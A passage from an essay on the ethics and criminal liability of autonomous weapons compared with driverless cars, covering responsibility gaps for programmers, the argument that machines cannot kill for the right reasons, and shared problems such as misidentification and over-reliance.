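Criminal law also treats the people behind the two technologies differently. Bo compares road deaths with the war crime of *indiscriminate attack*, which covers attacks that strike military targets and civilians without distinction. An autonomous weapon that can't tell them apart might carry out such an attack even if nobody wanted it to.

The offences differ first in the harm they require. Manslaughter and negligent homicide require a death. For the war crime of directing an attack against civilians, Additional Protocol I requires death or injury, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, does not require that anyone be hurt. Bo thinks this difference matters little for programmers, because prosecutors must in any case connect the programmer's work with what the machine did much later.

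The required state of mind matters much more. The table summarises Bo's account, using the American Model Penal Code for the road offences.

| Programmer's state of mind | Death on the road | Indiscriminate attack in war |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless (saw the risk) | Manslaughter | Enough for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, but disputed under the Rome Statute |
| Negligent (should have seen it) | Negligent homicide | Not a war crime |

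Suppose a programmer neglects to test whether a vision system recognises motorcyclists at dusk. If a car kills a rider as a result, the programmer could be charged with negligent homicide. But if an army installs the same software in a weapon and the weapon kills a civilian on a motorcycle, the neglect is not a war crime.

Few programmers will intend to attack civilians, so most cases are likely to involve attacks they didn't intend. Bo therefore warns that if recklessness isn't enough to establish guilt, programmers would escape responsibility for war crimes in most of the situations people expect.

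The two responsibility gaps therefore have different causes. After a road death, prosecutors have an offence to charge but may be unable to find one person who should have foreseen the risk and had a duty to prevent it. After an attack on civilians, they may find such a person but have no war crime to charge them with. Compulsory insurance and product liability can also compensate the victims of a car crash, while civilians injured in war usually have no comparable claim. These differences give ethicists at least some justification for the double standard that Dombrovszki complains about.

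War crimes law can still punish negligence in some cases. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent. But this requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a weapon doesn't count as one. National military law can also punish carelessness. For example, American service members can commit dereliction of duty through neglect. Neither rule would normally cover a civilian programmer at a private company, so these rules narrow the gap more for soldiers than for the people Bo is discussing.

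### Can a machine kill for the right reasons?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser look for an objection that would apply to weapons without ruling out useful civilian machines. They begin with the traditional principle that a state must have a just cause for war and must fight because of that cause. They extend this to individual soldiers, who should act for the right reasons whenever they decide matters of life and death. An autonomous weapon can't act for moral reasons, so they conclude that there is something wrong with using one even if it always makes the same decision as a good soldier.

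To show why reasons matter, they borrow an example in which someone gives Mary flowers. Mary receives the same flowers either way, but giving them to cheer her up is generous, while giving them to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. The indifferent soldier in their other comparison is a sociopath who joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and who takes no pleasure in hurting people. They think anyone troubled by sending him to fight should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon.

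Purves and his colleagues realise that the same objection might apply to driverless cars. They hope to exempt the cars because driving has a peaceful purpose and because cars make lethal decisions only rarely, whereas weapons make them routinely. They would not be very worried if these distinctions failed, because they think any machine that makes life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high standard, which perhaps none can.

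Dombrovszki thinks the argument from rarity is too vague, because it doesn't specify how many lethal decisions a machine may make. The argument also depends on whether one counts per machine or in total. If each of a million cars faced a lethal dilemma once in 10,000 years, the fleet would face 100 a year, the same total as 50 weapons that each attacked twice a year. And if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies, it is still wrong when it happens rarely.

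His other reply is that soldiers carry out orders and their commanders bear the main responsibility, so it may be enough for the commanders to have the right intentions. Armies would want weapons with no moral sense because such weapons follow orders precisely. In his words, the resemblance to the sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature". But this relies too much on commanders' intentions. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and a soldier who notices children beside the target can hesitate for a reason the commander never considered.

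Other philosophers have attacked the argument against autonomous weapons more directly. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that soldiers sometimes act for the wrong reasons, so it may be better to use weapons that can't act for the wrong reasons than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the argument unsound.

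Comparing the machine with the human it replaces may distinguish cars from weapons better than either purpose or rarity does. A soldier often has time to recognise a moral reason and act on it, but a driver with 1.44 seconds does not. Handing the decision to a car therefore removes little moral judgement from the emergency itself, and engineers can exercise some beforehand. By the same standard, an automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles would be easier to accept than a weapon that searches for human targets over several hours.

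This defence works only if somebody exercises that judgement. If a manufacturer never considers how its cars should treat motorcyclists, neither the car nor anyone who designed it has acted for a moral reason.

### What the two still share

These differences are enough to reject Dombrovszki's claim that we must accept both technologies or reject both. But some problems arise with both, because they don't depend on whether the machine is meant to hit anyone.

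With both weapons and cars, people still fix rules in advance and apply them to strangers. A loitering munition's target description and a car's cost function can both work in the cases their designers imagined and fail in one they didn't. This problem is probably greater for weapons, because enemies keep changing their tactics, but it lasts longer for cars, which may follow a rule for years on thousands of roads.

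Both machines can also misidentify what is in front of them and so apply a correct rule to the wrong object. Bo compares the Tesla that failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky in 2016 with weapons whose sensors must cope with smoke and camouflage. Enemies have a reason to disguise targets or feed a weapon false data. Such attacks are less likely on the road, although stickers on signs and road surfaces can make a car ignore a speed limit or swerve into oncoming traffic.

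Over-reliance affects both groups of users. Drivers stop paying attention to a system that nearly always works, and commanders with too little training may overestimate what a weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions can feel less responsible for the results, which would make the tracing condition harder to meet.

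Finally, a human may have control only in name, like the Patriot crew in 2003 and the operator in the motorway example. An army can sometimes give its crews more time or better information about a target, but a carmaker can't do that for an operator when the obstacle first appears 40 m ahead.
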